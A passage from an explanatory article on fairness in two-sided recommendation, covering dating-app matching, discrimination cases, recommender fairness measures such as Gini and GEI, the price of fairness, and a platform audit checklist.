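So removing the envy costs less than 2% of the matches.

Maximising Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, leads to the coin toss. If Abe is first with probability $x$, he expects $(1+x)/2$ matches and Cal expects $0.9\,(2-x)/2$. The product is largest at $x=1/2$. Cal's lower acceptance rate doesn't affect the answer, because it only multiplies the product by a constant.

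Tomita and Yokoyama use a separate product for each side and improve them in turn:

1. Adjust the women's lists to increase the product of the men's expected matches, leaving the men's lists unchanged.
2. Adjust the men's lists to increase the product of the women's expected matches, leaving the women's lists unchanged.
3. Repeat until the lists stop changing.

As in Do and colleagues' welfare method, an extra match counts for more the fewer a person already expects.

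If everyone looks only at the first place on their list, lists that maximise both products are doubly envy-free. First places are then like divisible goods, and maximising the product divides them as a market would if everyone had the same budget. This argument fails when people look past the first place, because nobody can occupy two places on the same list. Tomita and Yokoyama show that the remaining envy is small if everyone has enough people on their own side with similar predicted interest. They don't prove that the algorithm always reaches lists that maximise both products, but it converged in their main simulations.

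Those simulations had 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, which makes 8,000 ordered pairs in which the first person could envy the second. A popularity level of 0 means tastes are unrelated, and 1 means everyone agrees on who is attractive. Each cell shows the expected number of matches, then the number of pairs with envy.

| Popularity level | Mutual interest | Maximum matches | Nash welfare |
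|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133; 81 | 136; 21 | 136; 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 101; 1,339 | 108; 84 | 106; 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 81; 3,748 | 91; 2,465 | 80; 2 |
| 1 | 80; 3,877 | 80; 3,877 | 71; 2.5 |

Removing envy is almost free when tastes differ, but costs 12% of the matches at a popularity level of 0.8.

On data from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform, maximising matches gave 111 expected matches and 765 pairs with envy, while maximising Nash welfare gave 90 matches and 45 pairs with envy. Ranking by mutual interest gave 106 matches and 1,373 pairs with envy. A platform that switched from maximising matches to maximising Nash welfare would lose 19% of its matches to remove most of the envy, which affects about 1% of the 79,600 pairs. That seems a large loss for the benefit, although the count doesn't measure how strong the envy is.

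A parameter $\alpha$, as in Do and colleagues' welfare function, gives options between maximising matches ($\alpha=1$) and Nash welfare ($\alpha=0$). On data from speed-dating events with 551 people, ranking by mutual interest gave 179 matches and 11,459 pairs with envy. Nash welfare gave 132 matches and 35 pairs with envy, and $\alpha=0.2$ gave 149 and 376. A simpler method fills all the first places with the best one-to-one matching, then all the second places, and so on. It gave 180 matches and 1,754 pairs with envy, which is better than mutual interest on both counts.

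The speed-dating figures for Nash welfare and $\alpha=0.2$ come from a faster, approximate version of the algorithm, which loses some matches. On the Japanese data, maximising matches with the approximate version gave only 97 matches, fewer than ranking by mutual interest did. The exact version took over 1,000 seconds with just 50 people on each side, so neither version is ready for a platform with millions of users.

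### Counting matches after congestion

A match on a dating app only lets two people message each other, and someone with ten matches today probably won't pursue them all. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account for CoupLink, a Japanese dating service with over 1.5 million cumulative users. Men usually send the first like on CoupLink, and the researchers call a mutual like a "date".

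For each man and woman, CoupLink predicts the probabilities that he logs in, that he likes her, that she logs in, and that she likes him back. The product of the four is the pair's dating rate. The existing system mostly shows each man the women with whom he has the highest dating rates, so women who readily return likes appear on many men's lists.

To discount crowded dates, Sekiya and colleagues assume that a woman with several dates on one day pursues one of them at random, which they call an effective date. If she expects $\mu$ dates, she has at least one with a probability of about

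$$1-e^{-\mu},$$

which is also her expected number of effective dates. One woman who expects five dates contributes 0.99 effective dates, while ten women who expect half a date each contribute 3.9 in total. The measure therefore rewards spreading dates out by design.

They then treat recommendation as many-to-many matching. Each man's list has a maximum length, and each woman has a cap on her expected dates. Deferred acceptance is simple here because both members of a pair rank each other by the same dating rate. The platform goes through all pairs from the highest rate to the lowest and recommends the woman to the man unless his list is full or she has reached her cap. Later pairs never displace earlier ones, because men and women both prefer partners with higher rates.

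For example, suppose a woman's cap is 0.5 and three men have dating rates with her of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2. The man with 0.3 always has her on his list. The man with 0.25 sees her with probability 0.8, which uses up the remaining 0.2, and the man with 0.2 doesn't see her. Under a cap on the number of men, a man who rarely logs in would count as much as one who is online every day.

The researchers simulated a day on CoupLink with about 8,000 men, 5,000 women and lists of 65.

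| Method | Dates per man | Effective dates per man | Men with a date | Women with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance that he likes her | 0.040 | 0.024 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Highest dating rate | 0.123 | 0.058 | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| CoupLink's existing system | 0.118 | 0.058 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Cap of 140 men per woman | 0.103 | 0.061 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Cap of 1.5 expected dates per woman | 0.093 | 0.062 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

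Compared with the existing system, the cap on expected dates increases effective dates by 7% and the share of women with a date by 8%. But it reduces total dates by 21% and the share of men with a date by 19%, so the more equal result for women makes men worse off. The best caps were loose. The average woman expected 0.15 dates a day, so a cap of 1.5 affects only a few very popular women.

CoupLink tried this cap in the Kanto region, which includes Tokyo, for two weeks from 13 January 2026, and kept the existing system in the Kansai and Tokai regions. Sekiya and colleagues compared how outcomes changed in Kanto with how they changed in the other two regions. Women in Kanto received about 0.26 more likes on average. The changes in dates, effective dates and the share of people with a date were too small to distinguish from zero, and women sent slightly fewer messages.

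The results look better without the 0.1% of cases in which a woman was most in demand on a given day. Effective dates then rose by 0.003 per man, the share of women with a date rose by half a percentage point, and messaging didn't change. This evidence is weak because it leaves out the women whose dates the cap was meant to reduce. The researchers call their significance tests suggestive because they had only two areas to compare. They justify the cap by pointing out that the women most in demand received 4.6% of all recommendations, but their dates led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's dates.

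### Fair shares or enough matches

*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a platform should aim for fairness at all. On a large Japanese dating platform, users with few matches were much more likely to leave within a month, and the first few matches made the most difference. The paper's method, MRet, therefore predicts how each match changes a person's chance of staying, and recommends the people for whom the combined gain to them and the viewer is largest.

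In a simulation based on that platform's data, most pairs had no chance of matching. A method that gave people exposure in proportion to their expected matches retained fewer users than one that simply maximised matches, and MRet retained the most. Fair exposure does little for people when they are shown to viewers who are unlikely to match with them.

But retention is the platform's goal and can conflict with users' interests. Someone who would stay without any matches is no more likely to stay after getting one, so MRet's objective gives no weight to helping them. People with no alternative platform could therefore get the fewest matches.

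### Behaviour that the models treat as fixed

All these methods take the probabilities of applying and accepting as given, but people change their behaviour in response to the market. *Effects of Market Size and Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Fong, 2024) reports an experiment in which a dating platform told users the minimum number of men and women nearby. Larger numbers of potential partners made users less likely to take part and made those who did more selective, while larger numbers of rivals made them less selective. A cap that sends more likes to less popular users may therefore make them choosier, which would lower the acceptance rates that the platform used to set the cap.

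Acceptance rates also depend on what people know. In an experiment reported in *Online Dating* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025), some users could see for free who liked them, which users normally have to pay for. They matched with people less similar to themselves. A model trained on data from before the change would have attributed the effect of that cost to a preference for similar people.

Users can also ignore their lists and search for themselves. Su and colleagues calculated whether a person would gain by following lists that maximise total matches when everyone else followed their own interests. Everyone gained in the simulated market, but only a small share of users did on the dating site. So the method could fail to attract enough users, even though most would benefit if everyone adopted it.

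### Acceptance rates that reflect prejudice

If users reject people because of their ethnicity, a system that learns from those rejections will predict low mutual interest and recommend those people less often. They then get fewer matches both because others reject them and because fewer people see them.

The Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its algorithm discriminated against people with darker skin. The algorithm learned partly from users' preferences, and people with darker skin seemed to have fewer chances of a match, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Breeze took the problem to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In September 2023, the institute decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination, as *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) describes.

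Tests for envy can miss this problem. Suppose prejudice lowers the probability that Eve accepts Cal from 0.9 to 0.45. With a coin toss for first place, Abe still expects 0.75 matches and Cal only 0.34. But Cal would also expect 0.34 if he had Abe's places, so he doesn't envy Abe, and the lists are doubly envy-free. Maximising Nash welfare at least keeps Cal's chance of first place at one half, whereas maximising matches always puts him second. A cap on expected dates doesn't protect him either, because the platform still deals with his pairs late, when other men may have used up the women's caps.

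Ershov, Fong and Yildirim found that mobile dating sites increased same-race pairing, whereas desktop sites had mainly reduced sorting by education and employment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when dating goes online?* (2026). The abstract doesn't separate the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices.

In hiring, the bias can arise before anyone applies. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing mainly "typically female professions" to women. It also said that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, as Dotto reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. A woman who never sees an advertisement can't apply, and the employer can't accept her. Records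 of applications and acceptances would not reveal the problem, so an auditor would need to know who saw each advertisement.

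## Measuring fairness to both sides and what it costs

An auditor who knows which customers saw which products can calculate how fairly a platform treats each side, but two reasonable measures of fairness can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### Several measures on one set of lists

Suppose six customers each see two of the six products A to F, and every place on a list counts the same. Customers 1 to 5 value the products at 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order. Customer 6 has the opposite taste and values F at 5 and A at 0. Two systems produce these lists:

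| Customer | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | A, C | A, C |
| 4 | B, C | A, C |
| 5 | C, D | A, D |
| 6 | D, E | E, F |

Under System 1, the products A to F have 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 viewers. Under System 2, they have 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

The simplest measure for producers is the share who reach a floor. There are 12 places for six products, so the highest floor every product can reach is two viewers. Four of the six products reach it under System 1 and three under System 2.

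The Gini index measures inequality across all producers. With the exposures sorted from lowest to highest as $e_1,\dots,e_n$, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{j}(2j-n-1)\,e_j}{n\sum_j e_j},$$

which is $22/72$, or 0.31, for System 1 and $24/72$, or 0.33, for System 2. Entropy is $-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is product $j$'s share of all the places. It is higher when exposure is more equal.

The generalised entropy index (GEI) has a parameter $\alpha$ that sets which end of the distribution matters most. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, recommend it for auditing recommender systems. With $\bar e$ as the average exposure,

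$$\mathrm{GEI}(\alpha)=\frac{1}{n\,\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_j\left[\left(\frac{e_j}{\bar e}\right)^{\alpha}-1\right],$$

except that $\mathrm{GEI}(1)$ is the average of $(e_j/\bar e)\ln(e_j/\bar e)$ and $\mathrm{GEI}(0)$ is the average of $\ln(\bar e/e_j)$. Equal exposure gives zero. A low $\alpha$ puts the weight on producers with little exposure, and a high $\alpha$ puts it on those with a lot.

On the customers' side, mean envy averages how much more each customer would value someone else's list than their own, counting zero when they like their own at least as much:

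$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne i'}\max\big(0,\;u_i(L_{i'})-u_i(L_i)\big),$$

where $L_i$ is customer $i$'s list. Mean envy ignores how good the lists are, so an auditor also needs the utility of the worst-off customer, as a share of what their best possible list would give them.

| Measure | System 1 | System 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products with at least two viewers | 67% | 50% | System 1 |
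| Products with at least one viewer | 83% | 100% | System 2 |
| Gini | 0.31 | 0.33 | System 1 |
| Entropy | 1.55 | 1.58 | System 2 |
| GEI(0) | infinite | 0.19 | System 2 |
| GEI(1) | 0.25 | 0.21 | System 2 |
| GEI(2) | 0.17 | 0.25 | System 1 |
| Mean envy | 0.67 | 0.33 | System 2 |
| Worst-off customer | 56% | 78% | System 2 |

Gini and entropy rank the two systems differently. System 1 leaves F with no viewers, and System 2 shows A to nearly everybody. Neither measure is wrong, but someone has to decide which problem is worse before looking at the scores.

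Fairness measures also disagree on real data. Li and colleagues compared eight fairness methods on beer reviews, treating breweries as producers and tuning each method to keep about 90% of the original recommendation quality. With one underlying recommender, FairRec had the better Gini (0.666, against 0.683 for the re-ranking method ElasticRank), while ElasticRank had the better entropy. FairRec also scored better on GEI(0) and ElasticRank on GEI(2), so FairRec suits a platform concerned about breweries nobody sees, and ElasticRank suits one concerned about a few breweries dominating.

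The GEI also splits exactly into inequality between groups of producers and inequality within them. The between-group part is the GEI that would remain if every producer had its group's average exposure. Suppose A, B and C are established products and D, E and F are new. Under both systems, the established products average three viewers and the new ones average one, so the between-group part is the same.

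| GEI(2) | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Within groups | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.167 | 0.250 |

The inequality within groups comes from the new products under System 1 and from the established ones under System 2. A platform that wanted to help new products would have to change both systems, although the totals suggest that System 1 is much better. The shares of inequality within and between groups also depend on how the groups are defined. On data from the games platform Steam, Li and colleagues found that differences between groups usually explained much more of the inequality when they grouped publishers by how often people played their games than by catalogue size.

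### Where the measures go wrong

Rampisela's thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025), found flaws in every measure of exposure for individual products that it examined. The most common flaw is that a measure cannot reach its supposed best or worst value. A Gini of 1 would require one product to fill every place, but nobody sees the same product twice. In the six-product example, the worst case is that everyone sees the same two products, which gives 0.67, so System 2's 0.33 is half the worst possible score.

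The other end of the scale can also be out of reach. The Last.fm data used to test FairRec has 1,892 customers and 17,632 artists. With one recommendation per customer, the Gini is at least 0.89 even if everyone sees a different artist. Rampisela corrects this by rescaling:

$$G'=\frac{G-G_{\min}}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}},$$

where $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$ are the best and worst values possible for that number of customers, products and places.

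The share of producers at or above the floor is uninformative when there are fewer recommendation places than products. The highest floor everyone can have is then zero viewers, which every producer reaches, so a platform with a huge catalogue scores 100% whatever it recommends.

Producers with no exposure cause a different problem. If a product never appears, the entropy formula takes the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Rampisela tested seven recommenders on a filtered version of the same Last.fm data, with 2,823 artists, and the standard formula gave no value for any of the seven. Leaving products that never appear out of the sum fixes this.

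GEI(0) has no such fix, because it really is infinite when a producer has no exposure. Li and colleagues add a tiny amount to every producer's exposure, but the result depends on the amount. For System 1, adding a trillionth of the average exposure gives a GEI(0) of 4.5, and adding a millionth gives 2.2. On the Steam data, one method left two publishers with no exposure and another left none. The first scored worse than the second when the added amount was a trillionth of the average, but better when it was a millionth. An auditor should therefore also ask how many producers had no exposure.

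Some measures can't distinguish between systems that give each customer a single list. One of them averages the squared differences between the exposure each customer gives each product and the exposure a random list would give. The result is the same for every such system, because every customer's list has the same places with the same weights, whichever products fill them.

Group averages also hide differences between individual customers. In an example from Rampisela's experiments, a group of 11 customers had an average recommendation quality (NDCG) of 0.546 and a group of 901 had 0.471. The Gini coefficient between the two groups was 0.037, which looks almost perfectly fair. Across the individual customers it was 0.446, because quality varied widely within each group. The pattern held across eight recommenders and three datasets.

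Mean envy has a similar weakness, and it can also be zero when most customers have poor lists. If System 1 showed everybody E and F, nobody would envy anyone, even though five of the six customers would have a list worth 1 out of a possible 9. The worst-off customer's utility would reveal this, but it depends on one person, who may just have unusual data. Reporting the average utility of the worst-off tenth of customers is a reasonable compromise.

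Rampisela found that many existing scores that combine relevance and fairness barely respond to changes in either, and some always stay close to "perfectly fair". Rampisela suggests measuring the two separately and then calculating how far a system is from the best trade-offs that the data allow. A platform can then also check whether it is giving up more relevance for fairness than it has to.

### When a floor for producers is cheap

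A platform can sometimes improve fairness with almost no loss of accuracy by changing its recommender. On Rampisela's Last.fm data, with lists of ten, the most accurate recommender had an NDCG of 0.223 and showed 43% of the artists to at least one person, while another had an NDCG of 0.219 and showed 68%. Any estimate of how much a fairness rule reduces accuracy should start from a comparison like this one.

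Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, ask what determines the cost once a platform does impose a rule. In their model, each customer $i$ sees a single product, which is product $j$ with probability $\rho_{ij}$. A match is worth $w_{ij}$ to both the customer and the product. They measure each side against the best it could have if the platform ignored everyone else:

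$$U_i=\frac{\sum_j\rho_{ij}w_{ij}}{\max_j w_{ij}},\qquad I_j=\frac{\sum_i\rho_{ij}w_{ij}}{\sum_i w_{ij}}.$$

So $U_i=1$ if customer $i$ always sees their favourite, and $I_j=1$ if everyone always sees product $j$. Let $I^*$ be the highest value that the worst-off product can have. The platform then solves

$$\max_\rho\ \min_i U_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_j I_j\ \ge\ \gamma I^*,$$

where $\gamma$ runs from 0 (no protection for products) to 1 (full protection). Without protection, everyone sees their favourite and the worst-off customer has a utility of 1. The price of fairness is how much of this the worst-off customer loses at $\gamma=1$.

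Suppose there are two products, and each customer values one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The price depends on how many customers prefer each product:

| Prefer A | Prefer B | Worst-off customer at $\gamma=1$ | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.84 | 16% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.56 | 44% |

In the first row, showing everyone their favourite is already as fair as possible to both products. In the last, each product must appear half the time, and every customer shown B would have preferred A. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for any number of products and two kinds of customer with exactly opposite rankings, the loss to customers is smallest when the two kinds are equally common and grows as one comes to dominate.

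If a platform took the market in the first row and imposed full protection separately among those who prefer A and those who prefer B, each half would look like the last row and the price of fairness would rise from zero to 44%. Greenwood and colleagues therefore advise applying such rules to the whole population instead of to separate submarkets.

### Customers the platform knows little about

The second theorem concerns new customers. With no data about someone, a platform might assume that their tastes are the average of everyone else's. Suppose 40% of customers value A at 10, B at 2 and C at 1, and another 40% value C at 10, B at 2 and A at 1. The remaining 20% are new and split evenly between these two types, but the platform estimates that all of them value A and C at 5.5 and B at 2.

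B is nobody's favourite, so full protection means showing it to some customers anyway. A known fan of A contributes 10 to A's utility and a new customer only an estimated 5.5, but both contribute 2 to B's. Raising the worst-off product as far as possible therefore means always showing B to new customers and showing it to known customers about a third of the time.

New customers then get 20% of the utility that their favourite product would give them, while known customers get 72%. If the platform had known everyone's tastes, every customer would have got 62%. With no protection for products, it could have shown new customers A or C at random, which would give them 55% on average. Maximising the worst-off customer's utility doesn't help, because at $\gamma=1$ the rule for products leaves the platform no choice about what to recommend.

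In the general result, mistaken estimates need not reduce the worst-off customer's utility by more than half when products have no protection, but they can eliminate nearly all of it when products have full protection.

### The arXiv test

Greenwood and colleagues tested both ideas with a recommender for new papers on the preprint site arXiv. Without a fairness rule, more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching any reader, even when there were as many readers as papers.

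The experiment used 14,307 computer science papers from 2020 as the products and 20,512 authors who had also posted earlier papers as the customers. An author's utility for a paper was the similarity between its text and that of the author's closest earlier paper. These scores only loosely predicted which papers the authors later cited. Each test used 200 random papers, 500 authors and 50 values of $\gamma$, and the results are averages over ten tests.

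The worst-off reader lost fairly little until $\gamma$ reached about 0.9, after which the loss rose steeply. Groups of authors with similar interests lost more than random groups, as the theory predicts.

The result for new customers was less alarming than the theorem. When the researchers pretended to know nothing about a tenth of the authors, the worst-off author did badly even with no floor for papers ($\gamma=0$), and adding one made little difference. The gap between known and unknown tastes was widest with no floor, so a floor may not be what harms new customers in practice.

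The model assumes that a match is worth the same to both sides. Greenwood and colleagues expect the loss from fairness to be larger, possibly without limit, when the two sides value a match differently. The model also recommends only one product per person, which matters a great deal.

### Longer lists

Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, extend this kind of model to lists of $k$ different products. They set the floor at a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest number of viewers that every producer can have. They test the model on MovieLens film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data.

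When each customer received one recommendation, the average customer lost almost no utility, however high the floor. When each received ten, the full floor reduced customers' utility by 15–25%, depending on the dataset.

The result for single recommendations is weaker than it looks for the full MovieLens data, which have 943 customers and 1,680 films. With one recommendation per customer, the highest possible floor is zero viewers per film, so customers lose nothing when it is imposed. The Amazon and simulated data have as many customers as products, so the full floor is one viewer per product. Customers lose little under that floor, which means that their favourites were spread out.

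A small example shows why fairness to products reduces the value customers get by more when recommendation lists are longer. Four customers have different favourites, A, B, C and D. The customer who likes A best has B as a second choice, and the other three have A. Each customer values their favourite at 10, their second choice at 8 and the other two products at 2 each. With one recommendation each, every customer gets their favourite and every product has one viewer.

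When each customer sees two items, showing everyone their favourites gives A four viewers, B two, and C and D one each. Equal exposure means two viewers per item, so the customers who like C and D best must each see the other's favourite instead of A. This lowers the total value from 72 to 60 (17%). Customers with different first choices often share a second choice, and each extra place on the list further reduces the variety that made it possible to meet the exposure floor without losing value.

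Seputis and colleagues give two explanations for how a platform can be fair to artists without making listeners worse off. The later one, that listeners have diverse preferences, fits the theory of Greenwood and colleagues much better. The one in their introduction is that a platform with 1,000 listeners and ten artists has plenty of room to give each artist 100 listeners. But if all 1,000 love the same artist, giving the other nine their share will disappoint 900 people.

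Customers lose much less utility when the floor is set below the maximum. In a test with 500 Amazon customers and 500 products, at half the full floor, customers' normalised utility was 0.95 with lists of ten and 0.94 with lists of 25. This is consistent with the small loss FairRec caused customers on the Google data at half the full floor.

### Protecting the worst-served groups

Seputis and colleagues also change what the platform maximises for customers. They divide customers into $G$ groups, for example by favourite film genre, and define a group's loss $\mathcal L_g$ as the average share of relevance that its members lose compared with their best possible lists. The platform then minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that banks use for the size of their worst losses:

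$$\min_{w,\,\tau\ge0}\ \ \tau+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max(\mathcal L_g-\tau,\,0).$$

Here $w$ is the set of lists, and $\tau$ is a cut-off that the solver chooses. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the GEI. The result is the average loss among the worst-served fraction $1-\alpha$ of the groups. With ten groups and $\alpha=0.8$, it is the average loss of the two worst-served groups. At $\alpha=0$ it is the average over all groups, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the loss of the worst-served group. The Amazon tests used 18 groups and $\alpha=0.95$. Since 5% of 18 is less than one group, the platform was in effect protecting only the worst-served group.

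Seputis and colleagues found that disadvantaged groups received 20–40% less relevance than advantaged ones when the platform maximised either average utility or the utility of the worst-off individual. The CVaR objective narrowed these gaps without much loss for other groups, but it doesn't protect individuals within a group. The result could also change with a different grouping, since they tried only one per dataset.

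### When a floor helps the business

In simulations where customers buy from their lists and products can sell out, floors of about 0.3 to 0.6 of the maximum often increased the share of stock that sold. Without a floor, too many customers see the same few products, which run out while others go unsold. The same should hold for second-hand clothes or hotel rooms, but a song can't sell out, so there is no reason to expect the same gain on a music platform.

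The simulations also showed higher total sales value. However, Seputis and colleagues had no price data and assumed that less popular products were worth more. Under that assumption, showing unpopular products raises sales value almost automatically, and they acknowledge that this isn't evidence about real revenue.

### An audit checklist

Someone who audits a platform that claims to be fair to both sides can work through these checks:

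1. Count viewers in the logs. The platform should state its floor as a number of viewers, and the auditor should check how many producers actually reached it and how many had no viewers. Fast approximate solvers can miss their own targets. In the Amazon tests by Seputis and colleagues, one left 7% of producers below the floor and gave about 10% of customers lists of the wrong length.

2. Compare predicted relevance with true relevance. A platform that judges customers' losses by its own predictions will miss the losses that its errors cause. In the example with new customers, the platform would estimate their utility at 36% of the maximum when it was really 20%. Past ratings are not a perfect check either. Researchers usually treat unrated products as irrelevant, as Rampisela points out, so they may overstate the cost of promoting products that few people have seen. The best test is to show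 a random group of customers their lists without the floor, and compare what the two groups buy, finish or return.

3. Report new customers separately. An auditor can count the recommendations that customers would not have received without the floor and see who got them. If new customers are a tenth of the total but received a third of these recommendations, they are paying for the floor. The same check works for customers with flexible tastes. Greenwood and colleagues cite an argument that such customers bear most of the cost and so have a reason to pretend to be fussier than they are.

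4. Add up exposure by seller. Suppose one seller has a single product with 100 viewers and another has ten products with 50 viewers each. The second seller has five times the total exposure but half the average per product. Li and colleagues use the average, which stops large catalogues from looking overexposed just because they are large. As with FairRec, a floor per product favours sellers with many listings, so an auditor should look at both figures. It is also worth asking whether the platform has lumped small sellers together. In the beer data, Li and colleagues merged 614 small breweries into one artificial producer, which could hide any inequality among them.

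5. Repeat the comparison with other measures and other random seeds. If two systems swap places between GEI(0) and GEI(2), the platform needs to say which concern its choice reflects. Small differences may also be chance. On the Steam data, Li and colleagues checked 12 such reversals by running everything five times, and one of them appeared in only a single run.

6. Follow exposure over time. Suppose System 1 reverses the roles of the products in the second week, so that F gets A's three viewers and A gets none. The Gini is 0.31 in each week but 0.11 over both, so a weekly audit would make the system look less fair than it is. The opposite error is more dangerous. A product that gets few viewers also gets few clicks, and a recommender that learns from clicks may then rank it even lower, so a floor that looks adequate today may have to do more work every month. Rampisela notes that researchers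 have done little to test measures that cover many rounds, so for now it makes sense to track simple numbers, such as each producer's total viewers since joining and the share of producers below the floor who leave.
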